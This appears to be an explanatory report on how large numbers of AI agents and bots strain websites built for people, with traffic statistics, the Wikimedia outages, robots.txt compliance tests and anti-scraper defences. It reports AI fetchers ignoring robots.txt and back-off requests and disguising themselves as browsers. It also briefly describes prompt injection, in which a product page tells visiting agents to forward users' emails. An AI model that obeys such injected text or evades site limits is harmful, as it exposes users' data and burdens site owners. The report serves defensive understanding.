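# Risks of very large numbers of AI agents on an internet built for people

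## What did the internet assume about its users?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment method. In 2026 such agents became an ordinary consumer product. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, launched personal agents called Dots for Pro subscribers in September and extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). These agents work on websites that people designed for other people. The owners of those sites set their prices, staffing and security expecting each visitor to be a person with limited time. A single agent that doesn't fit this expectation has little effect, but very large numbers of them may have a great deal.

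Bots are much older than AI agents. A bot is any program that uses the internet automatically, with or without AI. A crawler is a bot that visits pages in bulk to copy or index them, as search engines do, and scraping is the automated copying of content from websites. An AI agent online is also a bot, but it usually works for a particular person or organisation, called its principal. The term comes from the law of agency, which governs what happens when one person acts for another. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) apply this legal idea to software in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. In their view, an agent that does what its principal asked, within limits that would also bind the principal, is simply a means for the principal to use rights they already have. The agent oversteps if it also copies a website's content to train its developer's next model.

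### How an agent carries out a task

*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's announcement of 2 December, gives the example of a customer who bought a television a few weeks ago that the same shop now sells for $300 less. The customer's Dot is meant to detect the price drop, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the customer approves.

A language model cannot do any of that alone, because it only produces text. A surrounding program, which developers often call a harness, does the rest. It sends the model the goal, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools. The documentation of the open-source agent OpenClaw describes a tool as "a typed function the agent can call", meaning a named operation, such as searching the web or sending a message, with blanks for the details. The model returns either words for the user or the name of a tool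 with the blanks filled in. If it names a tool, the harness runs that tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again.

For the television, the model might first request the product page, which the harness fetches, adding the lower price to the record. The model then requests the policy page and the order confirmation in the customer's email, and compares the two dates. After asking the customer for permission, it opens the refund form, fills it in, submits it and reads the page that comes back. If that page shows an error, perhaps because the form required the order number without its hyphen, the model tries again. The cycle of reading, choosing a step, calling a tool and checking the result continues until the shop confirms the request or the agent gives up, and nobody has to write a program for this particular shop.

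Two shared protocols make such connections easier. The AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024. It provides a common format for describing tools and data sources to agents, so a developer can connect a calendar, for example, once instead of separately for every agent. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation, that June. A2A lets agents from different companies find one another and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists what it can do and how to reach it. Agents can also visit websites whose owners have never heard of either protocol, because an agent with a browser can use the same pages and buttons as a person.

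OpenClaw's public documentation clearly shows how much access people give agents. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published this free personal agent in November 2025, under another name. It runs on the user's own computer, relies on an outside language model and takes instructions through chat apps such as Telegram and Signal. According to the project's security documentation, OpenClaw can run any command on the computer, read and write files, use network services and, if the user connects WhatsApp, send messages to anyone. As of May 2026, its default setup for a single trusted user ran commands without asking for approval. The agent can also schedule jobs that continue after the conversation has ended and start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of the work. The developers' later guidance, OpenClaw's *Security*, adds that an agent with the messaging tool can by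 default write across different conversations and messaging services. However, on most chat channels, OpenClaw answers an unknown sender with a pairing code and ignores the message until the owner approves.

Dots have less freedom to spend money. Their purchases need the user's approval, as Ortiz notes, although they can now sign in to websites through a password manager. They will also soon have their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026).

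### What website owners took for granted

The internet's unstated assumptions about its users show in settings, prices and contracts, often only when something breaks them. *Your APIs Assumed One Human at a Time* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, describes a calendar service that allowed each user 60 requests a minute. Someone had chosen that limit years earlier, for a screen on which no person could click so fast. Then a customer switched on an AI assistant. Each time the user asked it to find a free hour the following week, it sent eight parallel processes to the calendar and hit the limit within three seconds. About half of the assistant's answers came out corrupted, though the customer's habits had not changed. This is one second-hand story, but the arithmetic applies generally, since a person would have to click once a second without a pause to reach 60 requests a minute.

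Site owners also counted on people's attention. Many websites are free because advertisers pay to reach the people who read them. When an agent visits instead, there may be no person to see the advertisements. Pattison and colleagues point out that the advertisements may not even load if the agent fetches only a page's underlying code, without a full browser.

People also sleep, go to work and forget things, and businesses can afford some commercial terms only because they do. A price-match promise presumably costs a shop little as long as few customers go back to check the price. In Keverenge's example, a Dot can keep watching an internet bill after the user has closed the app. If most customers had an agent checking prices this way, the promise would cost the shop more, even though every claim would be legitimate.

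Websites also rely on terms of service, the contract a user accepts by opening an account or using a site. Pattison and colleagues record that Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* are among the companies whose terms restrict automated access, and clauses such as "no bots" and "no credential sharing" are common. These contracts work because a user who breaks them can lose an account or face a lawsuit, so they assume a person who accepted the terms and has something to lose. When an agent uses the site, the principal it acts for may never have seen the terms, and the website may be unable to tell who the principal is.

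### Effort as an unwritten limit

The most important assumption was that using a system takes work. In 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions because AI had generated so many of them. Its editors had never needed to cap submissions, since writing a story takes days. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, see the same pattern in courts, newspapers' letters pages, academic journals and hiring. The difficulty of writing had limited how much people sent, and recipients cannot keep up when AI removes that limit.

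A simple model explains why the change can be abrupt. A person files a complaint, a claim or an appeal when the benefit they expect exceeds the cost of filing. An appeal that would bring in £400 and has a one-in-ten chance of success is worth £40 on average. If preparing it takes an evening that the claimant values at £60, the claimant does not file. If software cuts the cost to £1, the claimant files, and so does everyone else whose expected benefit lies between £1 and £60, even though the rules and the merits of their cases have not changed. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) use this reasoning in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, but caution that individuals seldom calculate so neatly, although large groups often behave as if they did. The effect does not depend on AI. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33%.

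To find out whether AI is having this effect on government, Schmitz and colleagues searched twelve countries for services under strain from a surge in requests. They kept a case only if officials or a credible outside source attributed the surge to AI. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 met this test, across 11 jurisdictions. Some German social courts, for example, largely blame AI-written claims for a 55% rise in caseload in 2025. The more serious cases involved court claims and objections to tax valuations, where few rules limited the length or number of submissions. The difficulty of these procedures had "historically gated who submitted, and how well". Governments have also built budgets around that difficulty. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so it assumes that some entitled people will not apply.

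The method cannot prove that AI caused the surges, and some of them began before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In 87% of the cases, a language model had produced legally sophisticated text with little effort from the user, but people almost always handled the rest of the process by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign of agents working through government websites by themselves, so their evidence is mostly about easier writing. Agents that filled in forms, gathered documents and chased replies would reduce the effort further. Some of this may already be happening unnoticed, because agents that use structured online forms are harder to spot than AI-written letters.

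Effort protects websites even where nobody thinks of it as protection. A product review takes a few minutes to write, so a shop with 500 reviews has probably had at least several hundred customers who cared enough to write one. A sign-up form with ten fields discourages anyone who wants a thousand accounts. The number of reviews or accounts is informative only because each one took somebody some effort.

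People often still do the reading and judging. The maintainers of Matplotlib, a widely used open-source library for drawing charts, do not accept code from AI agents. Tim Hoffman, one of the maintainers, gives the reason in a 2026 commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly: "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code." A volunteer may need an evening to check a proposal that an agent wrote in minutes.

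Losing the old limit has some benefit, because effort sorted people by time, money and patience, which are a poor guide to whether they have a point. The O'Reilly commentary also describes Hannah and Paul George, a couple in Kent who spent hundreds of hours trying to object to a building conversion near their home and concluded that the system was close to impenetrable without expensive lawyers. They built an AI tool that produces a formal objection in minutes, though planning officers still have to read every objection.

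### The deliberate defences

Website owners did not rely on effort alone, and four kinds of defence recur throughout the subject.

The oldest safeguard against bots is robots.txt, a file that a site owner places at a standard address to ask bots to stay away from some or all pages. It depends on courtesy because nothing enforces it. According to Pattison and colleagues, most scrapers complied before 2024, and site owners could catch many of the others by technical signs such as request rates too high for a human.

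A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus. CAPTCHAs no longer reliably tell people from programs. A rate limit caps the requests or actions allowed from one account or internet address in a given time, like the 60 a minute on the calendar service.

Account checks require a new user to confirm an email address or phone number, or sometimes to show an identity document. Rate limits depend heavily on these checks, because a cap of five reviews a day does little to stop someone who can open a thousand accounts. Using many accounts that look independent to gain influence is called a fake-account attack, or Sybil attack. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for government services partly because an office that knows who is applying can automatically enforce a limit per person.

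Agents can also confuse the pages they visit with their principal's instructions, because the model receives both as one stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. For example, a product page might include an instruction for visiting agents to forward their users' emails. A human shopper would find this odd and ignore it. Restricting who can message an agent does not remove the danger, because the text can arrive in a search result, an attachment or a web page. OpenClaw's developers say the problem "is not solved" and advise users to limit what the agent can access in case someone manipulates it.

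### Scripts and agents

Most of these defences date from a time when bots were scripts that repeated fixed steps. The repetition made them inexpensive to run, but also easy to detect. A programmer who wanted a competitor's prices wrote a script that opened a page, found the box with a particular label, copied the number and moved to the next page. If the site moved the box, the script failed until the programmer repaired it. A spam script sent everyone the same text, perhaps with the names swapped, so once a filter could match one copy, it could block the rest.

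An agent reads each page afresh, so it may need only an extra step or two on a redesigned site and has little trouble with an unfamiliar one. It can write each recipient a different message that includes a detail from that person's website. Pattison and colleagues add that agents can avoid the mouse movements and scrolling patterns that exposed earlier bots. An agent may also use an older kind of program, such as a scraping script that it runs over review pages when looking for a restaurant.

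Many of the older bots that ignored robots.txt harvested data or sent nuisance messages, and a site lost nothing by blocking them. But an AI agent may be doing only what its user could have done by hand, so a shop that blocks it may be turning away a customer.

Agents still cost more to run than scripts because every round of the loop calls a large model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that Dots went to Pro subscribers first partly because Dots need so much computing. OpenAI says efficiency gains allowed it to release them more widely less than three months later. The price of computing, rather than a person's patience, now limits how much agents do online, and that price is falling.

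This raises the questions of what agents do to the problems that bots already cause (scraping, spam, and the manipulation of votes, likes and reviews) and how agents' mistakes add up. If a thousand shoppers read an ambiguous refund policy, they will misread it in different ways and on different days, and the shop can deal with the complaints as they come. If those shoppers instead use agents that run on the same model, the agents may all misread it in the same way within the same hour. Errors that tend to occur together because they share a cause are called correlated errors, and designers of systems for people have had little reason to prepare for them on that scale.

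## How many agents are online, and what do they do there?

Nobody has counted the AI agents online, and it isn't obvious what a count would include. An agent runs only while it has work to do, and it may start several sub-agents and close them within a minute. Companies and researchers therefore measure what they can see, such as requests that reach websites, downloads of the tools that agents use, and accounts with the firms that sell agents. The best-known of these measurements does not separate agents from other bots.

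### Cloudflare's traffic split

In June 2026 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, announced that bots had overtaken people on the web. Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages, according to *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The share changes from day to day. *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (Thubron, 2026) put it at around 56%, with a high of 62% in the preceding week.

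The 57.5% bot share in Cloudflare's *Worldwide Overview*, the front page of its public statistics service Radar, covers only requests for HTML pages, the files that hold a page's text and structure. A request is the message a browser or other program sends to a server to ask for a file. Cloudflare's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as any non-human traffic, so the share includes search engines' crawlers, programs that check whether a site is still working, price scrapers and password-guessing scripts, as well as AI agents. It counts requests rather than visitors, so one crawler that copies 10,000 pages adds as much to the total as 10,000 people who open one page each.

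It also comes from a single company's network, although more than 20% of the web sits behind that network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in the Cloudflare blog post *Content Independence Day, one year on*.

Some reports nevertheless presented the figure as the share of AI agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that "agentic bots" accounted for 57.4% of all web traffic. Cloudflare's own staff were almost as imprecise. Weiss and colleagues announced that "agent traffic" had crossed a historic threshold, but it was all non-human traffic that had passed 50%. Their other data suggest that much crawling is for training AI models. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, 52% of requests in June were for training, and more than 36% came from crawlers that mix training with search and other uses.

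Bots were also numerous before personal agents became popular. Non-AI bots made half of all page requests in 2025, seven percentage points more than people, while AI bots made 4.2% on average, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet traffic grew 19% in 2025* (2025). The French security group Thales, which counts differently, says bots overtook people in 2023. Rynne Whitnah, a technical lead at IBM, calls the June figure "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one" in the company's *The web's top user?*.

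Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), published on 30 September, still puts the automated share at more than half and describes agents as its fastest-growing part. The most recent exact Radar figures cover all requests, including those for the images, scripts and other files that a browser fetches to display a page. Bots made 35.5% of these requests from July to September 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), an analysis of Radar by the data vendor TechnologyChecker.

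In June, bots made 34.8% of all requests and about 57.5% of page requests. Both figures can be true if a person's page view triggers roughly two and a half times as many requests as a bot's, which is plausible because many bots download a page's text but not its images.

Small movements in either figure mean little. On 24 September the bot share of all requests rose by about two percentage points within a day, and it rose on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare had changed what it classifies as automated. In the same Radar data, the category closest to an agent's visit is "user action", which covers pages that an AI service fetches because a user has asked it something. It made up 3.7% of AI crawling in the third quarter, but it doesn't include agents that look like ordinary browsers.

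### From one request to hundreds of page loads

A small number of agents can produce a large share of requests. In Prince's example, which Thubron repeats, a person shopping for a camera might visit five websites, while an agent doing the same task might visit 5,000. Even under much more modest assumptions, the agent would load hundreds of pages.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a good camera for under £500. Sandi Besen, a research engineer quoted by IBM, estimates that one question to a research agent leads to about 20 searches. If the agent opens six links from each page of results, it loads 20 results pages and 120 others. It then shortlists five cameras and looks up each one at 12 shops, which adds 60 product pages and brings the total to 200. The user decides to wait for a better price, so the agent reloads those 60 pages once a day for a week, adding 420 page loads. The request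 has now led to 620 page loads and at most one sale. A person who visited five sites and opened four pages on each would have loaded 20.

If four of 100 such shoppers use an agent, the four agents load 2,480 pages and the other 96 shoppers load 1,920, so agents make 56% of the page requests. These numbers are only illustrative, but a site owner who concluded from that 56% that most customers had switched to agents would be badly wrong, though the owner would still have to serve all 4,400 pages.

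### How fast agent traffic is growing

HUMAN Security, another company that sells defences against bots, does try to separate agents from other AI-driven traffic. It divides this traffic into training crawlers, which collect data in bulk for building models; scrapers, which fetch current information for AI search and similar products; and agents, which navigate pages, fill in forms and complete transactions. Its report, *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), found that agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year.

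That is about an 80-fold increase. A busy online shop that went from ten agent requests a month to nearly 800 might not notice. HUMAN Security acknowledges that the 2024 volumes started "from a very low base". Even in December 2025, agents were only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. Over the whole year, training crawlers made up 67.5% and scrapers 31.9%, which leaves about 0.6% for agents.

AI-driven traffic is only part of bot traffic. If agents' 1.7% share of AI-driven traffic also held on Cloudflare's network, where AI bots made 4.2% of page requests in 2025, agents would have made about 0.07% of page requests there at the end of that year. This estimate is crude, because the two companies see different websites and classify bots differently, and probably too low, because some agents are counted as people. But the true share would have to be several hundred times higher for agents to make most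 page requests.

Cloudflare sells controls over crawlers and HUMAN sells fraud protection, so both companies benefit when website owners worry about automated visitors. This may help explain why a growth rate of 7,851% gets more publicity than a share of 1.7%, but it is no reason to reject their measurements, which few others can make.

### What agents do on websites

Agents mostly look at things to buy. In HUMAN's 2025 data, 77% of agent activity was on product and search pages, 8.8% on account pages, 5% on sign-in pages and 2.3% at the checkout. Nearly half of the activity was on retailers' sites, and most of the rest was on media and travel sites.

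Cequence, which also sells protection against bots, examined 281,627 agent visits across five industries in mid-October 2026. In 85% of them, the agent was reading pages or comparing products, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*. In about one visit in seven, or some 40,000, it was booking, buying, signing in or managing an account. A year earlier, account, sign-in and checkout pages made up about 16% of the agent traffic that HUMAN saw. The two firms count different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but neither data set suggests that agents mainly come to buy.

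Visits that go beyond reading can still grow very quickly at a single company. Pogorelec describes a large telecom carrier that began to receive new automated traffic the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent in September. Within three weeks, this traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agents presented themselves as ordinary desktop browsers. They signed in, passed the carrier's extra security checks, reviewed bills, asked about trade-ins and put phones in shopping carts. Cequence rated more than 270,000 of these transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let them continue.

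Some agent traffic is abusive. HUMAN Security examined requests from installations of OpenClaw, the free personal agent, whose owners had left them exposed to the internet. Some faked visits that appeared to come from social media links. Others rapidly guessed the addresses of hidden directories on web applications, a common way to look for weaknesses. The company does not say what proportion of OpenClaw's traffic this was.

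### What tools people give them

Website traffic shows little about what agents do elsewhere, for example in email, company databases or files on a user's computer. For *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected software published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common format for connecting tools to agents. Each package, called an MCP server, offers an agent one or more tools. Stein began with 73,338 possible servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, then removed duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly described tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

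A language model then sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring money. To check the sorting, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein measured use by monthly downloads from two large software registries. The download data covered only 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools.

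Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Most action tools supported work with moderate consequences, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

A download records that somebody installed a tool, which an agent may then use a thousand times or never. The data also exclude the ready-made connectors in products such as ChatGPT, so Stein warns that the downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The shift towards action tools is therefore good evidence of developers' interests but weaker evidence of what ordinary users' agents do.

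Stein also considered the risks of very many agents acting at once. They could flood government websites or emergency phone lines, or withdraw money from banks at the same moment. In March 2026 Stein judged that such risks were "mostly theoretical" and had "not yet materialised". That was reasonable at the time. Some governments have seen surges in AI-written claims and complaints, but people still submitted nearly all of them by hand. However, Stein's data end in February, about seven months before two of the largest technology companies began to offer personal agents to the public.

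### How many people have one

Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, announced its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September in *Introducing Muse* (2026). Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer people use it regularly. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal company data from a few weeks after the launch, when just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and more than 4 million used it in some way.

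The number of paying ChatGPT subscribers sets a rough upper limit on how many people use OpenAI's Dots. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) puts that number at more than 100 million, including business accounts. OpenAI now includes Dots in its Plus, Pro and main business plans and switches them on by default for large organisations. Tens of millions of people may therefore have access to a Dot, but having access is even weaker evidence of use than having a Muse account.

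Dots are also becoming cheaper to run. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measure, GPT-6.2 Sol does harder everyday tasks for about a seventh of the cost of GPT-6 Astra, the company's earlier top model.

### Forecasts

The investor and engineer Rohit Krishnan has said that if people start using agents in earnest, "you get to a trillion agents very quickly". Axios' *The bot population bomb* took the remark from a podcast, and it is a guess that isn't based on any measurement. Its meaning depends on what counts as an agent. A trillion is about 125 for each person alive. If every short-lived sub-agent counts, the world would reach a trillion in a year once the average person started one every three days, which is easy to imagine. Running a trillion agents at once would take far more computing power.

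Cloudflare's finance chief, Thomas Seifert, made a comparable prediction in August, saying that bots could generate 1,000 times as much traffic as people, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026). From the June split of page requests, the ratio of bot to human traffic would have to grow about 740-fold. Some scepticism is warranted because Cloudflare sells services to websites that expect such growth. But its last well-known forecast underestimated the growth of bot traffic, as Prince said in March that bots would pass the halfway mark only at the end of 2027.

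## What happens to websites when agents do the reading?

Most bots and agents come to a website to read it, and the owner pays a small fraction of a cent to send each page. Owners could give pages away because some of the people who read them would look at an advertisement, buy something or come back. Scraping becomes a problem when a site has to send many more pages without gaining any human readers.

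### Why a bot's visit can cost more than a person's

Large websites keep copies of popular pages on servers near their readers, a practice known as caching. If nobody has opened a page recently, a request for it goes to the main data centre, where a server may have to assemble the page from a database. Caching works well for people because they mostly want the same few pages, but crawlers tend to go through the whole site. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added AI traffic to a caching system. The share of requests that missed the cache doubled once AI made up a quarter of the traffic.

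Some sites have far more pages than their owners realise. A library catalogue with ten search filters, each of which can be off or set to one of five values, can produce about 60 million different results pages, even if the library owns only 20,000 books. No reader would open more than a few dozen of them. A crawler that follows every link will keep requesting more, and hardly any will be in the cache.

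Bots also open many pages at once, so owners need enough servers for the busiest minute rather than the average one. They come back often, and Petrillo and Müller note in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides from the foundation that runs Wikipedia, that several teams at one company may each collect the same data. Bots also bring in no money. Even on Wikipedia, which carries no advertisements, about one human reader in 200 donates, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27.

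Suppose people open a million pages a month on a site that earns $2 in advertising per thousand pages, or $2,000 in total. Sending a thousand pages costs 2 cents from the cache and 40 cents from the main server. If 90% of people's requests hit the cache, the monthly bill is $58. Bots then load another nine million pages, of which only 40% are in the cache. These cost $2,232, which brings the bill to $2,290, while advertising still earns $2,000. The site now sends ten times as many pages at about 40 times the cost, with no increase in human readers. If the bots had requested the same pages as people, the bill would have been $580.

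### The Wikimedia Foundation's servers

The best-documented real case is the Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, April 2025) reported that the bandwidth the foundation used for images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of scrapers. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the requests that reached the core data centres, which were the most expensive to serve. These figures suggest that a bot's page view was more than three times as likely as a person's to reach the core data centres, although the two percentages may not cover exactly the same traffic.

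Scraper traffic leaves less room for surges of human interest. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of the 1980 presidential debate, which doubled the foundation's normal network traffic. Some of its internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. The foundation had built its network to handle such surges, but scrapers were already using part of the spare capacity.

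Some of the load may have been avoidable. In a reply to the article, the Wikipedia editor HaeB pointed out that the foundation had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted them all had to scrape them. Mueller answered that bots also scraped material available in bulk, probably because their operators preferred one tool that worked on every site.

Bots have also become harder to count. According to heise online's *Wikipedia*, some visits to Wikipedia in May and June 2025 that first looked human came from bots built to avoid detection. After a recount, human visits were down about 8%.

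In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation was still citing the 50% rise in bandwidth, but other signs of strain had appeared earlier that year. A March announcement of new API limits, copied in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), called the load "unsustainable". About a third of requests to the foundation's APIs, the interfaces through which programs fetch its data, came from unidentified senders. In its 2026–27 plan, the foundation aims to halve the time its reliability engineers spend fighting scrapers (Datta, 2026, *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*).

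In May 2026, scrapers caused a partial outage by overloading the Wikidata Query Service, which researchers and programmers use to run complex queries on Wikimedia's database of facts. The engineers' log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), shows how the problem spread. Queries began to time out on 7 May. The service's overload protection also slowed the program that updated its data, and as the data fell behind, another safeguard slowed requests to Wikidata itself. At the worst point, half of outside queries timed out and six servers held data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

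Engineers limited the heaviest users on Friday 8 May, but the outage lasted through the weekend. They had identified those users from a sample of one in every 128 requests, which missed one scraper. They found it in the full logs on Monday, and the timeout rate returned to normal once they blocked it.

AI agents may have been partly responsible. The foundation said in October that agents it believed OpenAI was running had made millions of automated requests to its sites (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). It said they had also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the service that failed, and that this traffic "may have contributed" to the outage (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*). OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment. The engineers did not name the scrapers' operators in their log, so the agents' share of the blame is unknown.

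### Archives, open-source projects and small shops

Most sites have far fewer engineers than Wikimedia to deal with bots. Bots can also distort the figures that site owners rely on. The Humanitarian Data Exchange, a public archive of data about crises, measures the use of its data mainly by web traffic. *Web traffic, AI bots and open data* (2026), from the Centre for Humanitarian Data, explains that the rise of AI bots has made that use harder to assess accurately.

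Sites that host open-source software are particularly exposed to crawlers because they offer a page for every past version of every file. A project with 1,000 files and 5,000 saved versions can have five million such pages, and the server has to generate each one from the project's history. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes the effect on SourceHut, a small code-hosting company. Its founder, Drew DeVault, wrote in March 2025 that he was spending between 20% and 100% of his time each week fending off crawlers, and that the site was having dozens of short outages a week.

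In January 2025, OpenAI's crawlers took down the website of Triplegangers, an online shop that sells 3D models to artists and game developers, according to readprocessor's *AI crawlers are making even the most generous websites miserable*.

### Who obeys robots.txt?

These cases mostly involve training crawlers. Search crawlers return to pages regularly to keep an index current for a search engine or chatbot. User fetchers load a page to answer a question someone has just asked. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites network data in which crawling triggered by users rose more than fifteenfold during 2025. A site owner may want different rules for each of the three types, and the usual place to set them is robots.txt.

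Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether bots comply with robots.txt. They posted three increasingly strict versions of the file on a busy university website, each for two weeks. The first told bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second limited most bots to one part of the site, and the third told most bots to stay off the site. The table gives the share of bot behaviour that complied with the mildest and strictest versions.

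| Type of bot | Waited 30 seconds | Obeyed the full ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training crawlers | 56% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 35% |
| AI assistants fetching for users | 91% | 100% |
| Browsers running without a screen, often used by scrapers | 4% | 1% |

Compliance varied widely among individual bots. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers always obeyed the full ban, while the one from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, almost always ignored it. The perfect score for assistants is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI's user fetcher, ChatGPT-User, obeyed the full ban but followed the partial one only 13% of the time. Kim and colleagues could also identify bots only by the names they gave, which anyone can fake.

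In a more recent test of user fetchers, between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues asked AI services questions about pages on two websites the researchers controlled, then checked which requests arrived. Anthropic's fetcher almost always read robots.txt first. ChatGPT-User never requested the file, and as far as the researchers could tell, xAI's fetcher didn't either. Both sites allowed all bots, so no fetcher broke a ban, but a fetcher that never reads robots.txt cannot reliably follow it.

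None of the services followed instructions to slow down either. When the test server returned an overload error with an instruction to wait ten seconds, OpenAI's fetcher retried too soon, Anthropic's did not retry, and xAI's sent its usual burst of overlapping requests, typically six per question. xAI's fetcher used only the first half megabyte of a long page but downloaded the whole page with each request, so one question about a 2-megabyte page could make the site send about 12 megabytes.

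### Is a user fetcher just a browser?

OpenAI says that because a person starts each of these visits, robots.txt rules "may not apply". A reasonable argument for this is that the user could have opened the page personally, and nobody expects Chrome or a screen reader for blind people to check robots.txt first. The robots.txt standard covers crawlers, and Chen and colleagues note that it does not address pages that a program fetches at a user's request.

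A browser shows a page only to the person who asked for it. The AI services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give the page to a model, keep a copy and use that copy to answer other customers. In every completed test of their developer versions, the service could use a page fetched for one account to answer a question from another without visiting the site again. The copies lasted about 30 minutes at OpenAI and up to a day or more at the other two. Reusing copies reduces the load on websites, but it makes these services more like a publisher's archive than a browser. Comparing an agent to a browser is much more convincing when the agent opens a page in its user's own browser and stores nothing for anyone else.

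The services also cache failures. Anthropic's service kept reporting a test page as broken for up to about 11 hours after the researchers had fixed the error. A short outage, perhaps one caused by bots, could therefore keep a page out of AI answers long after people can open it again.

### Blocks, decoys and puzzles

Since robots.txt depends on bots' cooperation, many owners block unwanted bots by name or internet address. Some bots make this difficult. xAI's fetcher, for example, identified itself as an ordinary Mac browser and used addresses on more than a thousand networks, most of them apparently outside data centres. Blocking all those addresses would risk shutting out human visitors. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a payment system, points out that owners who block a crawler used for both search and AI training may also disappear from search results.

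Limits on speed are gentler but can still restrict programs they weren't meant to. Wikimedia's 2026 rules set a low limit for anonymous programs and a higher one for those that identify themselves. The foundation exempted approved bots but warned that a few volunteers' tools might run into the limits.

Other owners try to waste the scrapers' time with decoy pages, which contain generated text and links to more decoys, hidden where people won't click them. Kim and colleagues mention a version called a tarpit, which produces endless fake pages. A bot that keeps following the links wastes its operator's money and reveals that it is a bot. But the owner has to pay to serve the decoys, and a search engine's crawler could get stuck in them unless it is set to avoid them. The invented text could also end up in somebody's answer if a user fetcher copies it.

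Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025, makes a visitor's browser do a small amount of work before it can open a website. The website sends the browser a random string of characters. The browser has to find a number that can be combined with the string and put through a standard scrambling function to give a result starting with a set number of zeros. No shortcut exists, so the browser tries one number after another. If the result has to start with four zeros and each digit has 16 possible values, this takes 65,536 attempts on average, or roughly a second on an ordinary laptop. The website checks the answer with one calculation and then gives the browser a pass, so the browser normally solves only one puzzle even if the person opens 20 pages.

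This system, known as proof of work, costs large scrapers very little. A scraper that solved a new one-second puzzle for each of ten million pages would need about 2,800 hours of processor time. At 4 cents an hour, that is about $110, which an AI company could easily afford.

Anubis probably stops many scrapers for a simpler reason: its usual puzzle requires JavaScript, the code that browsers run inside web pages. Mueller and colleagues found that only a fraction of Wikimedia's expensive traffic behaved like a browser running JavaScript. Chen and colleagues saw no sign that any of the three companies' fetchers ran it, so the puzzle would turn away user fetchers as well as bulk scrapers. It would also turn away people who have switched JavaScript off, but an agent that controls a full browser would get through.

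### Licences and charging by the page

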